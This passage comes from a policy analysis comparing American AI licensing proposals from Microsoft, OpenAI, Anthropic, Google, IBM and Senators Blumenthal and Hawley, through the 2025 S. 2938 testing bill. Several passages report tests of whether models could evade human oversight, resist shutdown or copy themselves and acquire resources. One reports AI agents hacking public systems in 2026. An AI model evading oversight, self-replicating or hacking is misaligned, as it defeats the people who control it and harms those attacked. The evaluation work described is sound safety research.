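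Microsoft was also inconsistent about which datacenters its plan would cover. In one place it referred to sites where developers build and deploy highly capable models, and in another to sites used for "testing or deployment". The second description could cover many more datacenters. Training a frontier model takes a highly specialized supercomputer, but Microsoft noted that running a finished model does not, and that GPT-4 already ran in datacenters in several countries.

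#### Know your cloud, customer and content

Banks must verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions, under a principle called "know your customer". Microsoft proposed an extended version for AI, which it called KY3C:

- **Know your cloud:** the developer of a powerful model must know which datacenters run it, and use licensed ones.
- **Know your customer:** in sensitive cases, the company that deals directly with a customer must know who is using the model. This could be the developer, the datacenter operator or the maker of an application.
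- **Know your content:** a label or other mark must tell the public when AI has produced something such as a video or an audio recording.

The first two would support licensing directly. The third is a disclosure rule, and Congress could adopt it without licensing anyone.

The comparison with banking has limits. A bank can see how much money a customer sends and to whom, but a datacenter operator cannot tell what a model is learning to do from the number of chips a customer uses. Microsoft also did not say who should collect and keep the customers' data when several companies are involved. In the mortgage example, the bank, the developer and the datacenter operator might each expect one of the others to do it.

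#### Microsoft's own stake

Under its own proposal, Microsoft would have needed a datacenter license, as would its competitors, because its Azure cloud service hosted GPT-4 and sold access to it. Developers barred from using unlicensed datacenters would have had to rent from a licensed company, possibly Microsoft, or build a datacenter that met the standards.

Microsoft addressed this in part, writing that developers should have several licensed vendors to choose from and could qualify with their own datacenters, and that an operator of critical infrastructure would not need a giant cloud provider "such as Microsoft". Still, a large company with secure sites and nearly 350 people working on responsible AI could meet the conditions more easily than a newcomer. The license would have burdened Microsoft too, since a regulator could have inspected its datacenters and refused to approve them.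 The paper alone does not show whether Microsoft made the proposal out of self-interest.

### A separate rule for critical infrastructure

Microsoft also wanted "safety brakes" on AI that controls systems such as power grids, water supplies and city traffic. It took the idea from Elisha Otis, who in 1854 had the cable of his elevator cut in front of a crowd to show that a brake would stop the elevator from falling.

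The government would first decide which systems needed brakes. Microsoft suggested starting with those that affect large networks, deal with physical inputs and outputs, act at least partly on their own, and could cause large-scale harm. A customer service chatbot at a power company would not be covered. Developers would have to design covered systems to detect unintended behavior and shut themselves off, and operators would have to test them regularly. These systems could run only in licensed datacenters, whose operators would be able to step in if the built-in brake failed.

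The rule depends on what a system does, not on how capable its model is. It would cover a fairly ordinary model if an electricity company put that model in charge of the grid. The datacenter license in Microsoft's plan was therefore meant both to help control frontier models and to provide a second brake on AI systems that run infrastructure.

Microsoft raised the objection that an AI system more capable than humans might get around the brakes. It answered that the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude and found neither capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. Those tests did not cover the later models that the objection concerned. Microsoft acknowledged that researchers would have to keep testing for such abilities, and used the point to argue for regulating frontier models directly.

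### What Microsoft left for later

Microsoft called its licensing proposals "early ideas" that would need more development, and said OpenAI would soon contribute more. It also committed to sharing its expertise to help governments define the licensing threshold, supporting their efforts to write the license requirements, and supporting enforcement.

None of these obliged Microsoft to act like a licensee before a licensing law existed. Elsewhere in the paper, the company made firmer promises about matters under its own control. It would implement a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. It would also have experts independent of its product teams test high-risk systems before deployment, and publish a yearly report on how it managed AI.

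Microsoft proposed no pass mark for any test, no grounds for refusing or withdrawing a license, and no penalty for training a model without one. It gave no details about the agency except that it would be new. A company can suggest a legal standard, though elected officials should have the final say.

Altman had taken a stronger position on these points when he told senators that a model should have to pass specific tests and that an agency should be able to revoke a license. Microsoft worked out the duties and enforcement in more detail. An official with both proposals still would not have known when to refuse a license.

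### OpenAI's papers

Three days before Microsoft's paper, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They used "superintelligence" to mean future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI, and thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years.

OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" said that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. For any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, the new body could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict their deployment. Tracking compute and energy use might help it find these projects. Companies could start by voluntarily following some of the rules that such a body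 might one day impose, and individual countries could then make them law.

This body would be stronger than its model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons but leaves the licensing of reactors to national governments. OpenAI did not say which of the new body's powers an American agency should have in the meantime.

The post mentions licenses only once, as an example of a burden that companies and open-source projects should not face below "a significant capability threshold". OpenAI treated its own products as below that threshold for the time being, writing that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. The post also raised the possibility of an agreement to limit how fast frontier AI capabilities could grow each year, a more drastic measure than licensing.

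#### The Commerce Department's consultation

OpenAI had a better opportunity to describe an American license three weeks later. In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department office that advises the president on technology policy, published 34 questions about how to hold AI companies accountable. It specifically asked about regulatory requirements "such as audits or licensing", so companies could give their views on licenses in direct response.

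OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), sent on June 12, supported registration and licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models. It suggested that developers might have to register training runs expected to produce such models. They might also need a license to create the models, which they would have to get before training. The license would have the same moving threshold that Altman later gave the Senate.

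OpenAI also wrote that licensing companies that provide computing power could be "a powerful complementary tool for enforcement". This is the same idea as Microsoft's datacenter license, and the two companies may well have discussed it, given how closely they worked together.

In the comment, OpenAI was more cautious about audits than Altman had been when he told Senator Kennedy he would require them. OpenAI wrote that more clarity was needed on how to choose qualified auditors with the right incentives, and that the standard they should apply was an open question. It ended its passage on licensing by acknowledging many open questions about the design.

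Ten days later, Altman reused much of that passage in his written answers to the Senate, so those answers are not independent evidence of detailed work. *AI labs' statements on governance*, a compilation of what AI companies said about regulation in 2023, reprints both texts.

### Anthropic's case for tests and registration

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked for mandatory rules but not for a license. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), sent to the NTIA in June, proposed that developers register large training runs with their own government before starting. They would report details such as the model's size, the total compute, the planned completion date, a safety plan, and their procedures for monitoring and halting the run. The government would keep this information confidential.

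Anthropic suggested 10²⁶ FLOP or more as a plausible threshold for the time being, and President Biden's executive order adopted the same number four months later. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft offered a usable number. Anthropic did not think compute was a good measure of danger but, like Microsoft, wanted to use it as a stopgap while researchers developed better tests of capability.

It also wanted the law to require external red teaming before release, meaning that outside experts would attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The developer would have to allow this, but the experts would not necessarily decide whether it could release the model.

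One part of the comment comes close to licensing. Anthropic wanted researchers to set a risk threshold and the government to then require that all models be tested against it. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would halt deployment and notify regulators, and the right safeguards would be determined "before allowing deployment". Anthropic did not say whether the regulator or the developer would decide to allow it. The plan would effectively require a license for release if the regulator decided, but would be a stricter form of self-regulation if the developer did.

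#### Whether the tests were ready

Anthropic had a practical reason to ask for research funding before the law set passing scores for tests. It told the NTIA that people outside AI companies often wrongly assumed precise tests already existed for the things they cared about. Seven doctoral students and a professor had needed about six months to build a single multiple-choice test of social bias.

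Tests for dangerous abilities were harder still. Anthropic had worked since November 2022 with the Alignment Research Center to find out whether its models could "survive and spread" by copying themselves and acquiring resources. Altman's best-known example of a licensing test addressed much the same danger. Anthropic reported that the auditors still relied heavily on the company's own staff, who knew best how to get the most out of the model. A licensing office in 2023 would therefore have needed applicants' help to test their models.

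The auditors would also have needed unusual access. Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on examples of a task, often enables it to do new and complex tasks, so an auditor who tests only the ordinary version may miss what a criminal could make it do. But giving auditors the weights creates a risk of theft. Anthropic was building a system that would let the Alignment Research Center fine-tune a model without handling its weights. Anthropic also warned that a model may contain dangerous information even if red teamers fail to extract it.

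Anthropic was also more specific than Altman about persuasion, one of the two capabilities he had named to Senator Ossoff. It suggested measuring whether a model could significantly change the beliefs of a diverse sample of people on a given topic. Researchers could run that experiment, but lawmakers would still have to decide how large a change was too large, and Anthropic asked them not to write fixed standards while the science was at such an early stage.

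These problems are a reason not to issue licenses in 2023 based on a simple pass or fail. They matter less for OpenAI's idea of licensing later models, because the tests might have improved by then. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that the tests were immature, but OpenAI was ready to support a license anyway, while Anthropic asked for registration, compulsory testing and research funding.

### Google's preference for existing agencies

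Google published its white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, on May 19, three days after the Senate hearing. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced it in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023). In the paper, Google recommended that existing regulators explain how their powers apply to AI and update their enforcement. Microsoft quoted this recommendation with approval in its own paper, so the two companies broadly agreed about the top layer of the stack.

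Google supported mandatory documentation and risk assessments for high-risk systems, with penalties for developers that did not comply. But it defined high-risk systems by their intended use, so a general-purpose model would not automatically qualify, however capable it was. High-risk uses included those that could significantly harm people or cut off their access to essential services. The experts who assessed a system could work for the company that made it, as long as they were independent.

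In its June comment to the NTIA, Google supported a "hub-and-spoke approach" in which a central agency such as NIST would advise the regulators of particular industries, "rather than a 'Department of AI'", as quoted in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023). A bank regulator would deal with AI in banking, and a health regulator with AI in medicine. But a frontier model can create dangers before anyone uses it in a regulated industry, and no existing agency was clearly responsible for those dangers.

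Google rejected a new AI department, which is not quite the same as rejecting licensing, since Congress could ask an existing agency to issue licenses. But NIST writes standards and does not license anyone, so a system built around it would be a poor fit for a license like Microsoft's. Some commentators treated Google as a straightforward opponent of licensing. Reason's opinion piece *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* praised the company's regulatory model as far better than the "top-down licensing scheme" of OpenAI and Microsoft.

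### Opposition from IBM, and Meta's uncertain position

IBM moved from doubt to open opposition during 2023. At the hearing in May, IBM's Montgomery said that some AI tools might need a license. The written answers of June 5 asked for rules aimed at the organizations that deploy AI to the public and saw no need for a new liability framework. Around the time of a business summit in India in August, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that "pausing or licensing AI altogether" would not be effective, according to Lokmat Times (2023). Because he said "altogether," he may not have been ruling out a narrower license.

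Krishna's policy statement of September 2023 clearly opposed licensing AI. IBM's *From Principles to Practice*, a later paper that restates it, calls an AI licensing regime "a serious blow to open innovation" that could lead to regulatory capture. In a fuller version of the argument, printed by IT-Online, IBM said that licensing would raise costs, which would hurt small companies and open-source developers most and strengthen a few large firms' hold on the market. IBM thought that AI would then be less secure and less innovative because fewer people would help shape it.

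This argument is strongest against a license for all AI. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to exempt small developers and most models, so the costs that IBM feared would fall mainly on companies that could afford to train frontier models. But IBM was right that a license could stop an open-source project from reaching the frontier. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot monitor it or check who is using it. Several of Microsoft's conditions would therefore be difficult or impossible for an open model to meet, however safe it was.

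IBM had a commercial interest too. Montgomery told senators that IBM focused on business customers and had limited dealings with the general public. Rules for the organizations that deploy AI would often apply to IBM's customers rather than to IBM.

Meta was the largest American company that gave away the weights of its most powerful models, so it had an obvious reason to dislike such conditions. Its position on licensing in 2023 is less certain. Meta (2024) told the NTIA in March 2024 that openness leads to "better, safer products" and supports national security, but it was answering a later consultation, about open models. Meta probably opposed Microsoft's plan, but this response does not prove it.

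### How wide the support was

The following table sorts the companies by their position, leaving out Meta.

| Company | Position in 2023 | Before training | Before release | Who would be in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | Supports a license | License, with notice of large runs | License, with internal and external tests | A new agency, helped by licensed datacenters |
| **OpenAI** | Supports a license for future models | License, possibly with registration | Possibly a risk assessment and safeguards | Not stated for the United States in its papers |
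| **Anthropic** | Supports testing and registration | Confidential registration | External red teaming | Government agencies, with NIST as a possible home for tests |
| **Google** | Prefers existing agencies | No requirement | Risk assessment for high-risk uses | Industry regulators, advised by NIST |
| **IBM** | Opposes a license | No requirement | Impact assessment for high-risk uses | Existing agencies |

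Only Microsoft and its partner OpenAI called for licensing. Anthropic's position was the closest to theirs, and a law requiring both registration and outside testing might have satisfied all three companies for a while. Google and IBM had a more basic disagreement with them, over whether the government should regulate a general-purpose model at all before someone puts it to a particular use.

The wider consultation shows the same pattern. The NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organizations or people writing on their behalf. NTIA reported in March 2024 that industry accounted for approximately 48% of that smaller group, which is roughly 85 comments. Imbue, an AI company that analyzed the submissions, found that businesses and industry groups generally pushed for self-regulation. Those that accepted government rules usually wanted them to be as narrow as possible.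 Hugging Face, which hosts open models, emphasized documentation and transparency, according to its *AI Policy @🤗*.

These comments are not a representative survey of the industry, because companies choose whether to answer a consultation and a trade association may speak for hundreds of firms in one letter. But they suggest that licensing received more attention in Washington than its support among developers would explain. Axios wrote in *NTIA calls for high-risk AI audits* (2024) that Microsoft and OpenAI had driven much of Washington's conversation about AI, and that the NTIA's work was a chance for competitors such as Meta and Google to be heard.

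## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework: what the senators' text said and what became of it

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced their one-page framework on September 8, 2023. The text, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, has five parts and about 500 words, roughly 120 of them on licensing. None of it would change the law if Congress passed it. Each of its 16 sentences relies on "should" or "must", and the senators left the definitions, deadlines, penalties and funding to a later bill.

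### The license and the office that would issue it

Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would give the oversight body information about its models and maintain four programs:

- risk management;
- testing before deployment;
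- data governance, which usually means controls on where training data comes from and how the company handles it;
- reporting of adverse incidents, such as a failure that hurts someone.

The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licenses and work with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general. It would report on technical progress and AI's economic effects, such as changes in employment. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, because the senators worried about regulatory capture and the "revolving door", the movement of people between a regulator and the companies it oversees.

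The license conditions concern what a company has in place, not how its model performs. A developer whose careful testing showed that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus would still meet the testing condition, because it had a testing program and used it. Any sensible version of the law would let officials refuse the license anyway, but the senators did not include that power in their text. They also did not mention the power to withdraw a license, which Altman had accepted in May.

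The senators left unclear whether a license would cover a company or a single model. They referred to "companies seeking licenses", which suggests something like a bank charter, where a company qualifies once and can then offer new products. Under such a license, a developer might release several models without seeking approval for each. Altman, by contrast, had described tests that each model would have to pass.

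Even supporters of licensing found the framework incomplete. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, endorsed it but said a bill must include specific criteria for the systems that need a license. The group wanted officials to examine a model's safeguards, the developer's protection against theft, and evidence about dangerous capabilities such as designing bioweapons. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, said the government would first have to define the safety, responsibility and harm it wanted companies to address.

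### A broader license than the companies had requested

The senators' framework named GPT-4, so it appeared to cover a model that OpenAI was already selling. Altman had wanted licenses only for future models. Under the framework, OpenAI could not have counted on selling its current products without a license, even temporarily.

Including facial recognition widened the framework's scope further. A face-matching program may have no other ability, and a small company can build one for far less than a frontier model costs. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to license models based on their general capability. The senators added a license based on use. IBM and Google also favored an approach based on use, but they did not want it to require a license.

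The framework sets no compute or capability threshold and does not exempt small developers or open-source projects. The Center for AI Policy suggested a "fast-track" exemption for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, including those for fraud detection and self-driving vehicles. That would have brought the license closer to what OpenAI wanted, but it would also have exempted many of the high-risk uses the senators had deliberately included.

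Unlike Microsoft, the senators did not propose licensing datacenters, so they offered no method for finding a company that trained a model without permission.

### Lawsuits and the other parts of the framework

The senators wanted AI companies to be liable when their systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that a court could recognize. The oversight body could enforce this, and injured people could sue. Congress would also clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI.

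Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online companies from most lawsuits over content that other people post. If someone posts a damaging lie about a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the person who wrote it but generally not Facebook's owner. A chatbot's answer is composed by the company's own model, so Section 230 may not protect the company. But a company could argue that its model only rearranges other people's words. The senators wanted to rule out that defense before a court had to decide.

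They treated the remaining subjects more briefly:

- **Exports:** Congress would limit transfers of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations.
- **Transparency:** Developers would disclose their models' training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give researchers the data they need to evaluate performance. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with AI. The oversight body would run a public database that included serious incidents.
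- **Consumers and children:** Companies that used AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer a human review. Consumers would control the use of their personal data, and strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

The sentence on human review shows how early a draft the framework was. Read literally, it gives companies the right to a review, but the senators must have meant to give that right to the people whose loan or job applications the companies reject.

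### How the license and the right to sue came together

In May, Blumenthal had doubted that a new agency would be enough, and Hawley had preferred lawsuits. By the subcommittee's hearing on July 25, Blumenthal had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record. He listed possible rules on which he thought bipartisan agreement was forming, starting with a licensing regime.

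In his opening statement that day, Hawley promoted the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, a bill on lawsuits that he and Blumenthal had introduced a few weeks earlier, and said that rights mean nothing if people cannot enforce them in court. He did not mention licensing, and the two senators had not yet written a bill to require it.

The framework included what each senator had emphasized. It also offered some protection against the failure Hawley expected from agencies. If officials were lenient with a company they had licensed, people it had injured could still sue, and state attorneys general might be able to act too. Blumenthal said in September that he and Hawley, as former attorneys general, had "a deep and abiding affection" for the powers of that office.

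The senators did not explain how licensing and private lawsuits would work together. If a licensed model harmed someone who then sued its developer, the company would argue that federal officials had already examined the model. Such arguments can succeed; in 2008 the Supreme Court held that FDA approval blocks many state-law suits over certain medical devices. A bill would have to settle whether a license gave developers any protection in court. Licensed companies would probably have wanted that protection, and Hawley would probably have opposed it.

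In July, Hawley also feared that one, two or three corporations would control AI and become "basically governments unto themselves". The conflict-of-interest rules might stop a company from influencing officials, but they would not help a new competitor pay for the four required programs.

#### The July witnesses

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who helped invent modern AI methods, called for licensing people and organizations. License holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce possible harm, and would have to allow independent audits. Regulators would restrict systems with unacceptable risks. He also wanted governments to prevent further public releases of large pretrained models, because anyone can cheaply retrain one for harmful purposes such as troll campaigns.

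Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing along with third-party testing, a national agency and an international coordinating body. He wanted regulators to recall systems that broke the rules, for example by defaming real people or helping terrorists build biological weapons. Russell said it was "no excuse" for developers to argue that their models have no notion of truth or that preventing such behavior is too hard. His approach, like drug licensing, would put the burden on the company.

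In his opening statement, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said new models should "have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, including tests by government national security experts. He did not use the word "license", but the requirement would amount to one if officials decided whether a model had passed. Anthropic's comment to the Commerce Department in June had been less definite about who would decide.

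Amodei's concern came partly from a six-month study that Anthropic conducted with biosecurity experts. They found that AI tools could already supply, incompletely and unreliably, some of the bioweapon-making knowledge that is missing from Google and textbooks. He thought there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. But he repeated Anthropic's warning that the tests were immature. He also said it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely, which is a serious difficulty for any license based on tests before release.

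### What the September witnesses endorsed

Four days after the announcement, the subcommittee heard from Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

Smith supported the license most strongly. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he called it "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" and compared it to a driver's license. He said a company could not offer a model or an application "until you pass through that gate". This describes a real license rather than registration, and it went beyond Microsoft's May paper, which had relied on existing law for applications such as a bank's mortgage software.

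His written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), was more cautious. He supported the senators' licensing regime but wrote that "a large variety of hugely important details" remained. He asked Congress to consider the effect on open-source models. He wanted the model license to cover a "discrete class" of highly capable frontier models and thought most AI models needed no new legislation. He also repeated Microsoft's request for datacenter licenses.

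Smith also suggested an easier first step, writing that "It's always better to learn to walk before trying to run." Congress could require companies bidding for federal contracts to declare that they had followed standards based on NIST's risk management framework. The requirement could apply first to AI systems that affect people's rights or access to important services. This rule would rely on companies' own declarations and would not require an official to approve their models.

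Some of the apparent agreement between Microsoft and the senators came from using the same term for different things. Smith praised the senators for recognizing the need for "safety brakes", by which Microsoft meant shut-off mechanisms for AI that runs critical infrastructure. The framework used the term for notices and human review when AI makes decisions about people. A bill would have needed separate rules for each, and Microsoft's support for one does not establish that it supported the other.

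Smith told the senators that their framework "doesn't attempt to answer every question by design". That made it easy for Microsoft to support, since no company could yet tell what the license would cost it. The framework is good evidence that the two senators agreed on a general direction and were willing to say so in public, but poor evidence of how they, or the companies that praised it, would react to a definition that covered a particular product. It is also no evidence of what the other 98 senators thought, since none of them signed it.

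Senator Kennedy, who sat on the subcommittee, said Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked deliberately designed, and he expected small steps. Under his own proposal with Senator Brian Schatz, consumers would learn when AI had generated content and who owned the AI. Senator Hirono asked what avoiding "half measures" could mean for a technology that people can use for anything.

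Dally said that AI services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing and certification "when necessary", with lighter rules for other uses. This approach would license uses of AI, much like the facial recognition part of the framework. He dismissed the fear of uncontrollable AGI as science fiction. He also said that no nation or company controls "a chokepoint to AI development", which is nearly the opposite of the view behind Microsoft's datacenter license. Nvidia sold chips to datacenters and had a commercial reason to resist controls on them, but Dally's argument that other countries could develop AI without American equipment still deserves an answer.

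Hartzog warned the senators against relying on audits, assessments and certifications. He considered them necessary but said companies turn them into box-checking exercises. He did not discuss licenses in his opening statement, but the criticism applies well to a license that depends on maintaining four programs. He wanted rules on how companies design AI, legal duties of loyalty and care, and bans on some practices, including biometric surveillance in public places. The senators proposed to license facial recognition, but licensing is a mistake for any use that is unacceptable under all conditions, as Hartzog believed some were.

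Hawley again did not mention licensing in his opening statement. He spent much of his time asking Smith why Microsoft let 13-year-olds use its Bing chatbot. He had just endorsed the license, but children's safety and the power of large companies clearly interested him more.

### The promised bill and the bill that came in 2025

Blumenthal missed his end-of-2023 target for a bill, and the two senators do not appear to have introduced one to create the licensing regime since.

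Narrower bills were easier to write than a licensing law. On the day of the September hearing, Hawley joined Senators Amy Klobuchar, Susan Collins and Chris Coons in introducing a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. Such a ban needs a definition of the banned content and some exceptions, such as for satire, while a licensing law also needs an agency with staff, a threshold for requiring a license and a standard for refusing one.

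On September 29, 2025, Hawley introduced a bill, cosponsored by Blumenthal, that dealt with frontier models directly. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, is written as legislation, with definitions, deadlines and fines. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law.

The bill requires a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in the program and, if the department asks, hand over the model's code, weights and training data. Government testers then try to defeat the model's safeguards and look for signs of dangers, including deception of its operators and loss of human control. The department sends the company a report. A company that releases such a model without taking part faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.

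Even if the report concludes that the model is dangerous, the bill gives no one the power to stop its release on that ground. It bans deployment only by companies that have not participated or have withheld information, so a company that cooperates fully can release a model that fails every test.

The Department of Energy might gain some power to delay a release, because the bill does not define when a company has finished participating. A company that released its model halfway through the tests would risk a dispute over whether it had complied. But this power to delay would be much weaker than a power to refuse.

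Press accounts made the bill sound more like a license than it was. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) referred to fines for operating "without government clearance", and Reason (2025) wrote that developers would submit information for "testing and approval". Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a specialist blog post, was more accurate. It noted that the Department of Energy would have no power to regulate developers, but argued that the duty to hand over information, backed by fines, would amount to "a de facto regulatory scheme" and would grow into active regulation.

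| | Framework, 2023 | S. 2938, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is in charge** | A new independent oversight body | The Department of Energy |
| **Models covered** | Sophisticated general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| **Before release** | A license, conditional on four programs | Participation in government testing |
| **Refusal because of test results** | Not described | No |
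| **Outside checks** | Audits of applicants | Government tests, with independent assessments where feasible |
| **Penalty** | Not stated | At least $1 million a day |
| **Private right of action** | Yes | No |
| **Conflict-of-interest rules for staff** | Yes | No |

The bill therefore kept the license's duty to deal with the government before release, its testing, and its ban on deployment by companies that refuse to cooperate. In 2023 the senators had asked developers to run their own testing programs. The bill would have the government test the models itself, which is a stronger check on a company's honesty. But it dropped the requirement to get the government's permission, along with the coverage of facial recognition and other high-risk uses. The result is closer to Anthropic's 2023 proposal for registration and compulsory outside testing than to what Altman or Smith described to the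 subcommittee.

The bill mentions licensing only as part of a plan that the secretary of energy would have to send Congress within 360 days of the bill becoming law. The plan would recommend standards, "licensing requirements" and possibly a new agency. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of this, and the program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

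Hawley said the bill would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". Blumenthal wanted a federal entity "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties, according to the press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. The senators may have judged that a Republican Congress would accept testing but not a licensing agency, or they may have wanted evidence before deciding on a license. The bill's text supports the second explanation, since it calls for regulation based on "empirical testing", but senators also have reason to present a compromise that way.

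At the May 2023 hearing, Altman had wanted an adjustable threshold, but under the bill a new definition from the secretary would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Blumenthal had insisted at the same hearing that a new agency would need money, but the bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News pointed out.

### Testing, liability and a power to block in 2026

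In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on the testing program in S. 2938. They did not replace the bill with a licensing bill that year. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election, and President Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a hoax. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

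Other ideas from the framework went into separate bills, and child protection advanced further than the testing program. Hawley's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026).

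Hawley also continued to press for liability. He had introduced a liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, in the same week as S. 2938. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, he called for laws that would hold companies responsible for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described this position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. He then introduced a bill with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Edward Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

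In September 2026, other senators, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the talks. Companies could challenge a block in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have.

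Such a power would go further than anything in S. 2938, but it might still fall short of a license. If the government must find a model unsafe before it can block it, the company can go ahead whenever officials lack the evidence, staff or time to object.

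## The proposals compared with rules that were fully drafted

An official reviewing an application for an AI license has to know whether the model needs one, what the applicant must prove, and when to refuse. OpenAI, Microsoft and the two senators supported licensing in 2023 but left almost all of this open. They could have filled some of the gaps, because other laws and papers already contained a compute figure, decision deadlines and grounds for revoking a license. Nobody had a usable safety standard for AI models, and the people who later drafted full bills did not produce one either.

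### What a licensing law has to settle

Congress would have to decide at least ten things, or appoint someone to decide them by a certain date:

- which models need a license;
- whether a company needs it to train a model, to release one, or both;
- who grants it;
- how safe a model must be;
- what evidence the applicant must submit;
- how long officials have to reach a decision;
- when they can revoke a license, and what happens to a company that acts without one;
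- how a company can appeal against a refusal;
- whom the office can hire and how much it can spend;
- how the rules apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights.

In the table below, "specified" means an official could apply the text as it stands. "Named only" means the text mentions the subject but leaves the decision for later. OpenAI's column covers Altman's testimony, his written answers, and the company's comment to the Commerce Department. Microsoft's column includes Brad Smith's September testimony.

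The last column covers a model bill, a complete draft that an outside group offers to legislators. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) presented this one in April 2024 as the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Microsoft, 2023 | Framework, 2023 | Model bill, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Named only: a threshold without a figure | Named only: a threshold without a figure | Named only: GPT-4 as an example | Specified: tiers starting at 10²⁴ FLOP |
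| **Act that needs permission** | Specified: development and release | Specified: development and release | Named only | Specified: four separate permits |
| **Who decides** | Named only: a new agency | Named only: a new agency | Named only: an independent body | Specified: three-judge panels in a new agency |
| **Standard of safety** | Named only: tests to pass | Named only: safety objectives | Absent | Named only: a score without a pass mark |
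| **Evidence required** | Named only: tests and audits | Named only: tests and risk assessments | Named only: four programs | Specified: a list for each permit |
| **Deadline for a decision** | Absent | Absent | Absent | Specified: 60 days |
| **Revocation and penalties** | Named only: revocation | Absent | Absent | Specified: suspension in emergencies, prison terms |
| **Appeal** | Absent | Absent | Absent | Specified: an appeals board, then the courts |
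| **Staff and money** | Absent | Absent | Named only: conflict-of-interest rules | Specified for staff, named only for fees |
| **Openly released models** | Named only: lighter rules below the threshold | Named only: a request that Congress consider them | Absent | Named only: officials weigh risks and benefits |

OpenAI and Microsoft each specified only one item, that a license should cover both development and release.

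The lack of an appeal process in the companies' and senators' proposals matters little, because American courts can already review most final decisions by federal agencies. The lack of a deadline for a decision is more revealing, because a developer that has spent $100 million on a training run loses money every week that its model sits idle. OpenAI would have been one of the first applicants, yet it never asked how long it might have to wait, probably because it had not yet thought through the process from an applicant's side.

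### How nuclear and drug licensing work in law

Congress seldom writes technical standards itself, so nobody should expect Altman to have specified a passing threshold that a statute would have left to an agency. The nuclear licensing law in the U.S. Code, a fair comparison, requires "reasonable assurance" that a company will build and run a plant according to the license, the law and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules. Taken alone, that standard is hardly more precise than "safe enough".

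But the law also requires the commission to make the standard concrete. A combined license for construction and operation must list the inspections and tests the company will perform and the "acceptance criteria" for the results. Meeting those criteria must be enough to provide the reasonable assurance. Before the plant starts up, the commission must find that the company has met them. The company therefore knows before it builds what it will have to show years later.

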